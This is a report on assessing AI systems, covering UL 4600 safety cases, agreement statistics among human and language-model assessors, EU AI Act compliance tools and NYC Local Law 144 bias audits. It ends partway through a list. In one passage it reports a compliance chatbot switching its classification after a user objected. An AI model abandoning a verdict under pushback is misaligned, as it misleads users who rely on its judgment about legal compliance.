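Whoever writes a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use, rather than from a checklist's questions, and has to explain how the evidence supports that claim. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, combines the two approaches.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 requires the safety case to cover a given application in a given environment. The standard also contains long lists of prompts, which are topics for the safety case's author to consider, particularly unusual conditions the vehicle might encounter. They are meant to help the author find gaps in the argument, so responding to all of them does not in itself make the case convincing.

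Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a university campus. Its safety case would include a claim that the shuttle detects people and objects well enough. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a draft of UL 4600 that would require the company to support this claim with at least two measurements. The false negative rate is based on how often the shuttle misses something that is there, and the false positive rate is based on how often it detects something that is not. The company could add other measurements and choose its own test methods.

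A list of prompts might remind the author to consider people in wheelchairs, people carrying umbrellas and heavy rain. If the company had never tested the shuttle in heavy rain, it could run more tests or change its claim to say that the shuttle operates only in dry weather. An ordinary checklist might only include the question of whether the company had tested pedestrian detection, and the answer would be "yes" even if every test was on a sunny day.

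A safety case can also reveal a problem that an assessor would miss by judging each risk separately. UL 4600 requires the overall risk to be acceptable and highly recommends adding up the individual risks. Suppose the shuttle has 50 hazards, each of which would cause one serious accident in 10 million hours, and the company's limit is one serious accident in a million hours. Each hazard's rate is a tenth of the limit, so a checklist with one row per hazard would show 50 passes. Together, however, the hazards would cause about five serious accidents in a million hours, which is five times the limit.

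The company chose this limit itself. UL 4600 does not define pass/fail criteria for safety, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out, and it leaves whoever writes the safety case to define "safe". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), by the driverless taxi company, describes the standard as "explicitly non-prescriptive" about the overall design process and safety methodology. This flexibility is useful because a campus shuttle and a motorway lorry need different evidence. But a safety case has the same weakness as the 60% minimum for RIOT, because its writer has to argue that the limit is acceptable and readers have to decide whether they agree.

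Safety cases can also become paperwork. A company might decide to launch its shuttle and only then pay a consultant to adapt a safety case from another project. The consultant could dismiss awkward prompts as "not applicable", giving a plausible reason for each. This might be harder to spot than an empty box on a checklist, because it takes an expert with plenty of time to find a missing step in an argument several hundred pages long. Even honest authors usually want the system to pass, so they may look harder for evidence that supports their claims than for evidence against them.

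An independent reviewer whose job is to find flaws in the argument would help, provided the company cannot replace a reviewer who finds too many. The author can also state in advance which results would prove the argument wrong. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aims to connect such arguments to monitoring. Evidence from development supports the argument at first, and measurements from the system in operation later replace that evidence.

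For example, the safety case might assume that the shuttle will miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. If records from its first year show that it missed five in 10,000, that part of the argument no longer holds. The company should then take the shuttle out of service until it has fixed the problem or shown that the shuttle is safe enough despite it. The company is more likely to do this if the safety case names the person who must decide, and if that person can stop the shuttle without asking a manager whose bonus depends on keeping it running.

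## Do different assessors, human or machine, reach the same result?

If a company fails an assessment and then hires a different assessor who passes it on the same evidence, the result depended partly on who did the work. City and state reviewers in New York, for example, reached very different conclusions about the same employers. Researchers can study such differences by having several people answer the same questions separately and comparing their answers.

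### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two assessors give the same answer, but it is misleadingly high when almost every item passes. Suppose two assessors each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 86. If each had chosen their 90 at random, they would agree on about 82, because they would both pass about 81 items (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail about one (0.1 × 0.1).

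Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is only 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The low figure reflects a real problem here, because each assessor failed ten items but they had only three of these in common, so the company would get two quite different lists of things to fix. If each assessor had passed 50 items instead of 90, agreeing on 86 would give a kappa of 0.72.

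Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two answers are close on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, and also works with more than two assessors or with missing answers. Any cut-off for acceptable agreement is a convention. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on evaluating AI agents, uses 0.80 as the minimum for deployment decisions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) quotes Krippendorff's lower threshold, an alpha of 0.67, below which data "should not be relied upon".

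### Four assessments of one recommender

*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) describes four assessments of the same system using the EU's self-assessment list. The system was a product recommender that a company had bought off the shelf for its Norwegian website for second-hand goods. Three researchers from the research institute SINTEF, with expertise spanning human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, each completed the list separately. A senior manager and a senior technical employee at the company completed the fourth assessment together.

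To practise, the researchers had each answered the questions on human agency and oversight and then discussed what the questions meant. Their final scores still differed widely. One gave the recommender zero for transparency, the other two gave it about 3, and the company gave it about 4. The main point of agreement was technical robustness and safety, which everyone scored low.

Even that agreement is hard to interpret, because the researchers had no security test results or performance evaluations. They may have thought that robustness was poor, or only that nobody had shown it was good.

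Tokas and colleagues attribute the variation partly to differences in expertise, interpretation and assumptions, and partly to limited access to documents. They did not ask the supplier for its documentation, because companies that buy AI often have to manage without it. The company's own staff could not answer several questions about how the recommender worked. The online tool has no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess. An assessor who treats missing information as a bad sign might give a 0 where someone who trusts the supplier gives a 3. The researchers could have avoided some of these guesses with a "not assessed" finding like the one in CEDAR-42001.

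Better documents would not remove all disagreement between assessors. A test can show whether a recommender withstands a particular attack, but people with complete information can still disagree about whether it is fair or good for society. The study by Tokas and colleagues cannot separate differences in information from differences in values. They describe the agreement as low without calculating a coefficient, which would have meant little for four assessments of one system.

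The company found the exercise "very little useful" for judging the recommender's quality or functionality, because the questions seemed aimed at firms that develop their own algorithms. The tool's standard recommendations include adding a stop button, which is more relevant to a robot than to an online shop. The company called the method thorough, and the researchers thought the process helped people discuss risks. They recommend using the scores to start a discussion rather than as measurements. This is reasonable advice, but a company can still publish only its most favorable chart.

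### Questions tied to particular files

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, obtained closer agreement with much narrower questions. An assessor scores each of the framework's 62 security controls from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong), using a written description of each level. For the test, they also listed the files that could count as evidence for each control. For instance, the assessor looks for files with names such as "sbom.json" to check whether a project publishes a list of its software components.

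Two assessors separately scored 15 controls in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. Their scores matched exactly in 18 of the 30 pairs (60%) and differed by at most one level in 29 (96.7%).

| Measure | Result | How it treats a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.41 | All disagreements count the same |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.58 | A two-level difference counts twice as much as a one-level difference |
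| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.73 | A two-level difference counts four times as much |

All three values come from the same 30 pairs, so a reader who sees that assessors reached "a kappa of 0.73" needs to know which kind of kappa it was.

Several features made these items easier to agree on than ALTAI's. Both assessors looked at the same files in a fixed version of each project. They scored an item 0 if the evidence was not there, so they did not have to guess what might exist elsewhere. Both gave a 0 in nine of the 18 exact matches, and agreeing that something is missing is fairly easy. Huang and colleagues also tested only controls that can leave evidence in a public code repository. Many of the other 47 depend on internal records, such as supplier reviews or security incident drills, and assessors might agree less often on those.

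Most disagreements arose when a document described a practice but no separate file proved it. For example, a security policy might say that developers scan code for vulnerabilities, even though the project has no automated check that blocks unsafe code. One assessor might give credit for the policy, while another might require proof that anyone followed it. The assessors differed by more than one level only on KServe's vulnerability scanning, which received scores of 0 and 2. If the evidence was still ambiguous after both assessors reviewed it again, the lower score stood.

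Such small differences could still affect the final results, although Huang and colleagues think they are unlikely to have much effect. Their software gives an attack the highest feasibility rating if any essential defence scores 0, and in seven of the 12 disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. Running the software on both sets of scores would show how much the results differ.

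Agreement can be higher still when assessors record only what a document covers. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with a background in AI research scored reports on AI models for their coverage of social impacts, without having to decide whether the models were safe or legal. In a sample of 390 items that two people had scored separately, the scores matched 85.4% of the time. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published when a model was released and 0.83 for later ones.

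### Three legal experts for each document

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gave assessors the harder task of judging how likely an AI system was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation needed for this, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts about invented high-risk systems. The excerpts covered eight uses, including hiring and emergency dispatch, and five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards subtle violations.

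Six people with legal training, from a law student to qualified attorneys, did the assessments. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Krippendorff's alpha for their scores was 0.651, just below his threshold of 0.67. Marino and colleagues consider this moderate agreement but too low for strong conclusions.

Two of the six assessors strongly affected the result because one tended to score low and the other high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept both assessors' scores to avoid excluding people after seeing the answers. This was the right decision, especially since a company cannot count on avoiding the strictest assessor in a real assessment.

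The experts disagreed most about an excerpt on risk management, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. If this had been a real assessment by one of them, the choice of expert would have determined whether the company was told that it almost certainly complied or that it almost certainly did not.

An excerpt that Marino and colleagues print shows how milder disagreements arise. It describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, an invented system that predicts road hazards. Most of its training data came from affluent city districts. The outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The developer had found this problem, partly corrected for it and added a warning to the instructions.

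The three experts scored SafeRoute 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with the article on data. The one who gave it a 2 thought some of the developer's justifications were unreasonable, but did not give it a 1 because the article has "few brightline requirements". Another gave the developer credit for identifying the gaps but thought a warning was not enough. All three had noticed the poor coverage of outlying areas, so they disagreed mainly about how much the law requires. A standard specifying how representative traffic data must be could help assessors agree.

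More precise wording cannot resolve every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, experts rated the safety of mental-health AI, and alpha, a measure of agreement, was close to zero or negative on several factors. When one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. The experts had different views of what such an AI should do, so the average of their scores might not represent anyone's opinion.

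### How closely language models match the experts

Marino and colleagues gave ten language models the same excerpts and very similar instructions. They compared each model's scores with the median of the three experts' scores. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median expert | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
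| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored within one point of the median expert on all but seven excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, scored more than half of the excerpts higher than the experts did and rarely scored one lower.

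Kappa does not show the direction of a model's errors. Grok 3 mini and o3 have almost the same kappa, but when they differed from the experts, Grok 3 mini was usually too generous and o3 was more often too strict. A company that relied on o3 might waste money fixing things that were already acceptable, while one that relied on Grok 3 mini might sell a system that broke the law.

Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 do not show that the model was more reliable than the lawyers. The two numbers are different statistics, and a median is a steadier target than one person's score because it removes some individual quirks. Marino and colleagues ran a fairer test on 60 excerpts, in which they left out one expert at a time and checked whether the model or that expert came closer to the remaining experts. Gemini tied with or beat the omitted expert about 91% of the time. It passed as a substitute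 for each of the three experts, while seven of the other models did not pass as a substitute for any of them.

Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical lowered its average score from 0.46 points above the experts' to 0.13 above. But its weighted kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, so it became stricter without getting better at telling good excerpts from bad ones. Taking away the text of the law reduced its kappa to 0.654.

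GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other (kappa 0.92) much more than either agreed with the experts, and both erred on the generous side. Shared errors reduce the benefit of using several models as a panel. If three models each got 10% of yes-or-no items wrong, a majority vote would be wrong on 2.8% of items if their errors were independent, but still on 10% if they all made the same errors.

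### Newer models

The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are considerably more capable. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) used newer models for a related task. Its tool, TERE4AI, reads a system's documentation and writes a list of requirements that the AI Act would impose on it. Five AI ethics experts rated 37 of these requirements for a hiring tool and a medical imaging tool. The study tested how well the tool writes checklist items, but did not test whether it can judge if a system meets them.

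Nearly all the experts' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. When the researchers divided the ratings into high and low, pairs of experts agreed 91% to 93% of the time, yet alpha ranged from only −0.13 to 0.16. One expert gave every requirement a 5 for correctness, while two others mostly gave 4s. The low alpha therefore means that the ratings contain little information about which requirements were better than others, not that the experts seriously disagreed.

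The researchers also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate the same requirements. They compared its ratings with the experts' majority ratings and with those of a program that rated everything high.

| Criterion | Matches by Claude Opus 5.5 | Matches by always answering "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Complete | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Clear | 31 of 37 | 35 of 37 |
| Specific to the system | 30 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

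Claude did no better than a program that had not read anything. This does not show that it judged poorly, because the experts had approved almost everything, so there were very few faults to find. It marked seven requirements as not specific to the system, including all six that at least one expert had objected to. A developer might find those warnings useful even though they count as errors in the table.

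Claude's verdicts also varied with its instructions. As the tool's built-in checker, it had rejected three of the 14 groups of requirements from which the researchers drew their sample. When it used the experts' instructions, it rated all nine sampled requirements from those three groups highly for correctness and completeness. A company that reports a model's verdict should therefore report the model's instructions as well as its name.

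### Severe violations

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) tests a tool that compares an AI system's model card, a structured summary of the system, with several laws at once. Three experts compared sections of model cards with articles of the EU's AI Act or California's privacy law, rating the severity of any violation from 0 to 5 for 324 pairs. This took them 8.7 hours on average. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.594. The tool's scores had a correlation of 0.626 with the experts' median and were within one point of it in 94% of cases.

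These results are less impressive than they look because low-severity cases were common and easy to match. The tool tended to understate severe violations, the ones a company most needs to know about. Yang and colleagues describe this as "caution", but a cautious compliance tool would err toward overstating severity.

They also chose the test sections by running their own tool and selecting those with the highest average violation scores. A section in which the tool had wrongly found nothing was therefore less likely to be in the test. A random sample would have given a better idea of what the tool misses.

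Models have also had mixed results with checklists in neighbouring fields. *ReCon* (2026) gave eight fairly small models the role of lead auditor for 93 controls from ISO/IEC 27002, the information security standard. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.038 to 0.528. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), models used a checklist to assess automated software workflows. They gave the same answers on 91% of items about modularity but only 33% of those about permissions, which can matter a great deal for security. These results are relevant to a company that runs a small model on its own computers to keep its documents private, but they do not show what the strongest current models could do.

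### Tools that companies can use now

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 publicly available tools that give companies an automated answer. One of them had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Most are questionnaires with fixed rules. Each questionnaire always gives the same result for the same answers, but two questionnaires can give different results for the same system.

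For example, one tool classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification". Another asked about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to what the Act prohibits. A company that used face recognition to let staff into its office could get a different result from each tool because the first tool's question left out these conditions.

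A tool based on a language model can also give different answers about the same system. Tao and colleagues gave one such tool the same system description twice, and it wrongly classified the system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The new answer was correct, but a user whose system really was prohibited could also object, and the chatbot might then change a correct answer to a wrong one.

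None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete and consistent before giving a result. The tools were also better at classifying systems than at checking whether those systems met the requirements. Ten covered the definition of a high-risk system, but only four or five covered each of the main requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A company could therefore learn from a tool that it has duties but not whether it fulfils them.

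Specialist tools are not always better than general ones. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested five specialist assistants and three systems built from off-the-shelf parts on 110 questions about the AI Act. Only two of the specialist assistants consistently outperformed the off-the-shelf systems. In one version of the test, the researchers told each assistant that its answer might contain invented information and scored only its second attempt, so an assistant that abandoned a correct answer lost points. The test measured knowledge of the law, which an assessor needs, but not the ability to judge evidence about a particular system.

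Larger companies can buy commercial platforms that support ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act or both. According to Yang and colleagues, some use questionnaires and others scan code or connect to a company's systems. The sellers generally keep the details confidential, so outsiders can't easily compare the platforms' answers with those of human auditors. Researchers have been more open about some other tools, such as an assistant that checks papers against the reporting checklist of the AI conference NeurIPS.

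*Governance-as-Code* (2026) compares an automated assessment with a manual audit. The automated assessment reproduced all eight of the auditors' findings for a chatbot and all four for a system that writes marketing text. For the chatbot, it took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the manual audit. The comparison covers only two systems and does not show whether the auditors missed anything. But if the time saving is typical, a company could repeat its assessment after every major change instead of once a year.

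### When assessors agree and are wrong

Assessors can agree on every item and still be wrong. For example, ten people could all have confirmed that the Dutch probation service had documented OxRec without any of them noticing that its formulas had been swapped.

Comparing a model with human experts has the same weakness. For the excerpt that the legal experts scored 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5. A model that also gave a 5 would count as exactly right, even if the expert who gave a 1 had noticed something that the model and the other two experts missed.

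An assessor who sees only documents also misses whatever they leave out. SafeRoute's documentation stated that outlying areas were underrepresented. If the developer had deleted those sentences, the three experts and a language model would probably have given higher scores. The experts might also have agreed more closely, even though the system would have been just as bad.

Marino and colleagues did not test this situation, because they told GPT-4.1 mini not to write violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. They wanted the faults to be in the invented systems. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can apply the law to stated facts. But real companies write their own documentation and usually want to pass, so the excerpts probably described faults more openly than many real documents would.

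Automated assessment makes this problem worse because a company can try again cheaply. Yang and colleagues report that their tool checks a system against five laws in less than two minutes for about $3. A company could submit 50 versions of the same model card for about $150 and keep the one with the best result, without changing its AI. A human auditor would probably become suspicious after far fewer versions. A regulator that used such a tool could keep the tool's exact instructions secret or ask for the earlier drafts.

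A program that examines the system as well as its documents can avoid some of these errors. In *Governance-as-Code*, the documentation for the marketing system acknowledged that the system generated content, but the content lacked the machine-readable mark that the AI Act requires. A person or program checking the output could see that the mark was missing, but someone who read only the documentation could easily have assumed it was there.

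## What happens when a checklist is required by law?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, has required employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to have it independently audited for bias every year. The law is the best-documented case of a mandatory checklist for AI, because employers must publish their audit results and academic researchers and state auditors have checked them. The researchers found few published audits and many gaps in them, and the state auditors found that the city rarely looked for violations.

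### What an employer has to do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out three main duties for an employer that uses a covered tool to assess people for hiring or promotion:

- It must make sure that an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
- It must publish a summary of the latest results and the date it began using the tool.
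- It must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

The notice must also explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out" of the tool. That goes further than the city's guidance, under which an applicant who doesn't qualify for an accommodation may have no alternative to the tool except applying elsewhere.

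These duties fall on the employer even if it bought the tool from a vendor, whereas the EU's AI Act makes the provider responsible for conformity assessment. The vendor can arrange an audit for its customers. The auditor must not work for the vendor or the employer or have a direct financial interest in either, and must not have been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

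The audit has only a few required parts. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor then compares the groups using the impact ratio. The published summary must include these results, the number of people in each group, the number whose sex or race is unknown, and an explanation of where the data came from.

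### What the impact ratio measures

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, as in the earlier example of ranking job applicants. US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone cannot establish whether an employer discriminated.

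Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 for women can comply by publishing that number, and can then keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Illinois took a more direct approach. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments that took effect there on 1 January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice.

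New York's approach depends on the published ratio helping applicants avoid a biased tool and giving employers a reason to choose a fairer one. But the ratio may not reflect outcomes at the employer that publishes it, because an auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool.

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.50, for women |
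| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.57, for men |
| Both employers pooled | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 1.00 |

Both employers could rely on the pooled audit because both contributed data. A woman thinking of applying to employer A would see a perfect ratio, although the tool selects men there twice as often as women. A third employer that had never used the tool could rely on the same audit for its first year without contributing data. The employers do not have to be hiring for the same type of job.

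Pooling has a legitimate purpose, since an employer with 12 applicants cannot calculate a meaningful ratio from its own data. The law could allow pooling and still require separate results for every employer with enough applicants.

The ratio can also mislead when a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them. In that case, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

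An auditor can leave out of the results any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a few people is unreliable. But since the limit is a percentage, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 from a pooled dataset of 100,000 applicants, even though that is enough people to estimate a selection rate to within about 2 percentage points.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) recommend abolishing the 2% rule. Their census figures put Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders at about 0.04% of New York's population, and American Indians and Alaska Natives at about 0.22%, so auditors can usually ignore both groups. Abolishing the rule would produce some very unstable ratios, which a minimum number of people would deal with better than a percentage.

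### What published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city had no public collection, so they spent hundreds of hours looking through company and auditor websites and using search engines. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

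In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone, which suggests that the requirement to report combinations is useful. But a low ratio for a small group can be due to chance, so the 53% figure doesn't measure the share of tools that discriminate.

Many of the ratios could also have been quite different if the auditors had known more about the applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The city does not let auditors fill these gaps by guessing from names or other information, so people with missing details drop out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If a is the number of known applicants from that group, s is the number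 of them selected, and x is the number of people with missing details, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the reported ratio for women is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not give their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 / 140, or about 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If the tool selected all 40, the rate for women would be about 61%, which is higher than the rate for men.

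When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both calculations use the worst case for whom the tool selected, so neither percentage is an estimate of how many ratios were actually below 0.8.

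Some audits used no data about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but it does not define that phrase or specify how to create the data. Test data was used in 16% of the reports in the collection. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. With enough random scores, every group's ratio will be close to 1, whatever the tool does.

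An auditor could learn much more by running made-up applications through the tool. This requires black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs without examining the model's inner workings. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least this much access, but Local Law 144 does not guarantee it. An auditor may receive only a spreadsheet from the company and have no way to confirm that the scores in it came from the tool.

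Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for Eticas, a company that sells software for these audits, identify the same problem. The mix of races in some published audits makes them suspect that the data did not come from New York. The law does not prohibit this, but the summary must explain the data's source. They recommend that regulators pick a small random sample of audited systems and run them together with the developers and auditors to verify the data.

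Other gaps in the reports came from failures to follow the rules. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so even this simple formula needed more detailed instructions.

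JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington also posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue on their websites, and these audits appeared to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers might explain this, but an applicant could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer they were applying to.

Some auditors give an overall verdict, as they would in a criterion audit, although the law does not require one. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. The law contains no standard for fairness, but applicants who see such a verdict might reasonably think that the tool had met one.

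### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the first large search for audits, which began a few months after enforcement did. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, but did not submit applications.

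| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used AI to assess applicants, or may have used it in a way the law does not cover. Others may have put the audit where the students could not find it, or sent notices by email, which the law allows and the students would not have seen. But some may have used a covered tool while unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding an audit they had paid for. Those employers would have been in violation, even though their websites would look the same as those of employers with no tool.

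Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many employers use covered tools, and the law does not make employers report whether they use them.

The employer initially decides whether the law covers its tool, which depends on how it uses the results. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including human judgement. Suppose two employers buy the same program to score CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written exercise 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. This employer doesn't need an audit if the score cannot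 overrule the other criteria, although a low score could still lead it to reject someone.

Many employers decided that the law did not apply to them. When Wright and colleagues asked employers about their compliance, 23 of the 26 that replied said this. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes lawyers whose clients gave similar reasons. Several of one lawyer's clients put their audits aside after the city's final rules of April 2023 clarified how much weight a tool's output had to carry for the law to apply. They argued that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. This may well have been true, but nobody outside the companies could check how much weight the output carried.

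Some employers took the simpler route of not using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others also avoided them, even though the city was not enforcing the law. An employer that stops using a tool has no audit to publish, so the law's success can look like noncompliance. Whether applicants benefit depends on how fair the tool's replacement is.

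The audits that employers published may be more favourable than those they kept private. In the first study, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. The first study's result is closer to the later finding of 53% than it seems, because the later figure is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. The 386 ratios came from just 13 distinct reports, so the nine low ones could have been spread across most of them.

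Those clients may have made a rational choice. The penalty for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. An employer with a low ratio would have to publish evidence that applicants could use against it in court. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they did not prove that employers were hiding bad results. The employer did not reply when they asked about the audit, and it may have stopped using the tool.

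### One violation or seventeen?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced the HireVue audits with matching results. DCI sells bias audits, so it could gain from stricter enforcement.

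DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

The 17 potential violations were not confirmed, and one company could have several. The 32 companies were also not a random sample. DCWP took them from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so companies that had published nothing were left out. The comparison therefore shows a weakness in the city's reviews, but not how many employers in New York break the law.

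According to DLA Piper, the state auditors concluded that the city had not followed its own procedures. Its staff had not used the department's formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office. Vague requirements, about which two careful assessors can disagree, are therefore probably not the main explanation here, and a better checklist would not have helped much if reviewers did not use the existing one.

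The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and that system also worked badly. When the state auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Even if the hotline worked perfectly, it would miss many violations. DCWP asks people to include the name and type of the tool in their complaints. Someone who never received a notice is unlikely to know that the employer used a tool, let alone its name, so employers that ignore the law entirely are the least likely to attract complaints.

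DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. This is a weak defence, because a department that loses most of the complaints and misses problems in its own reviews would not see much evidence either way. Still, it agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to:

- track complaints properly
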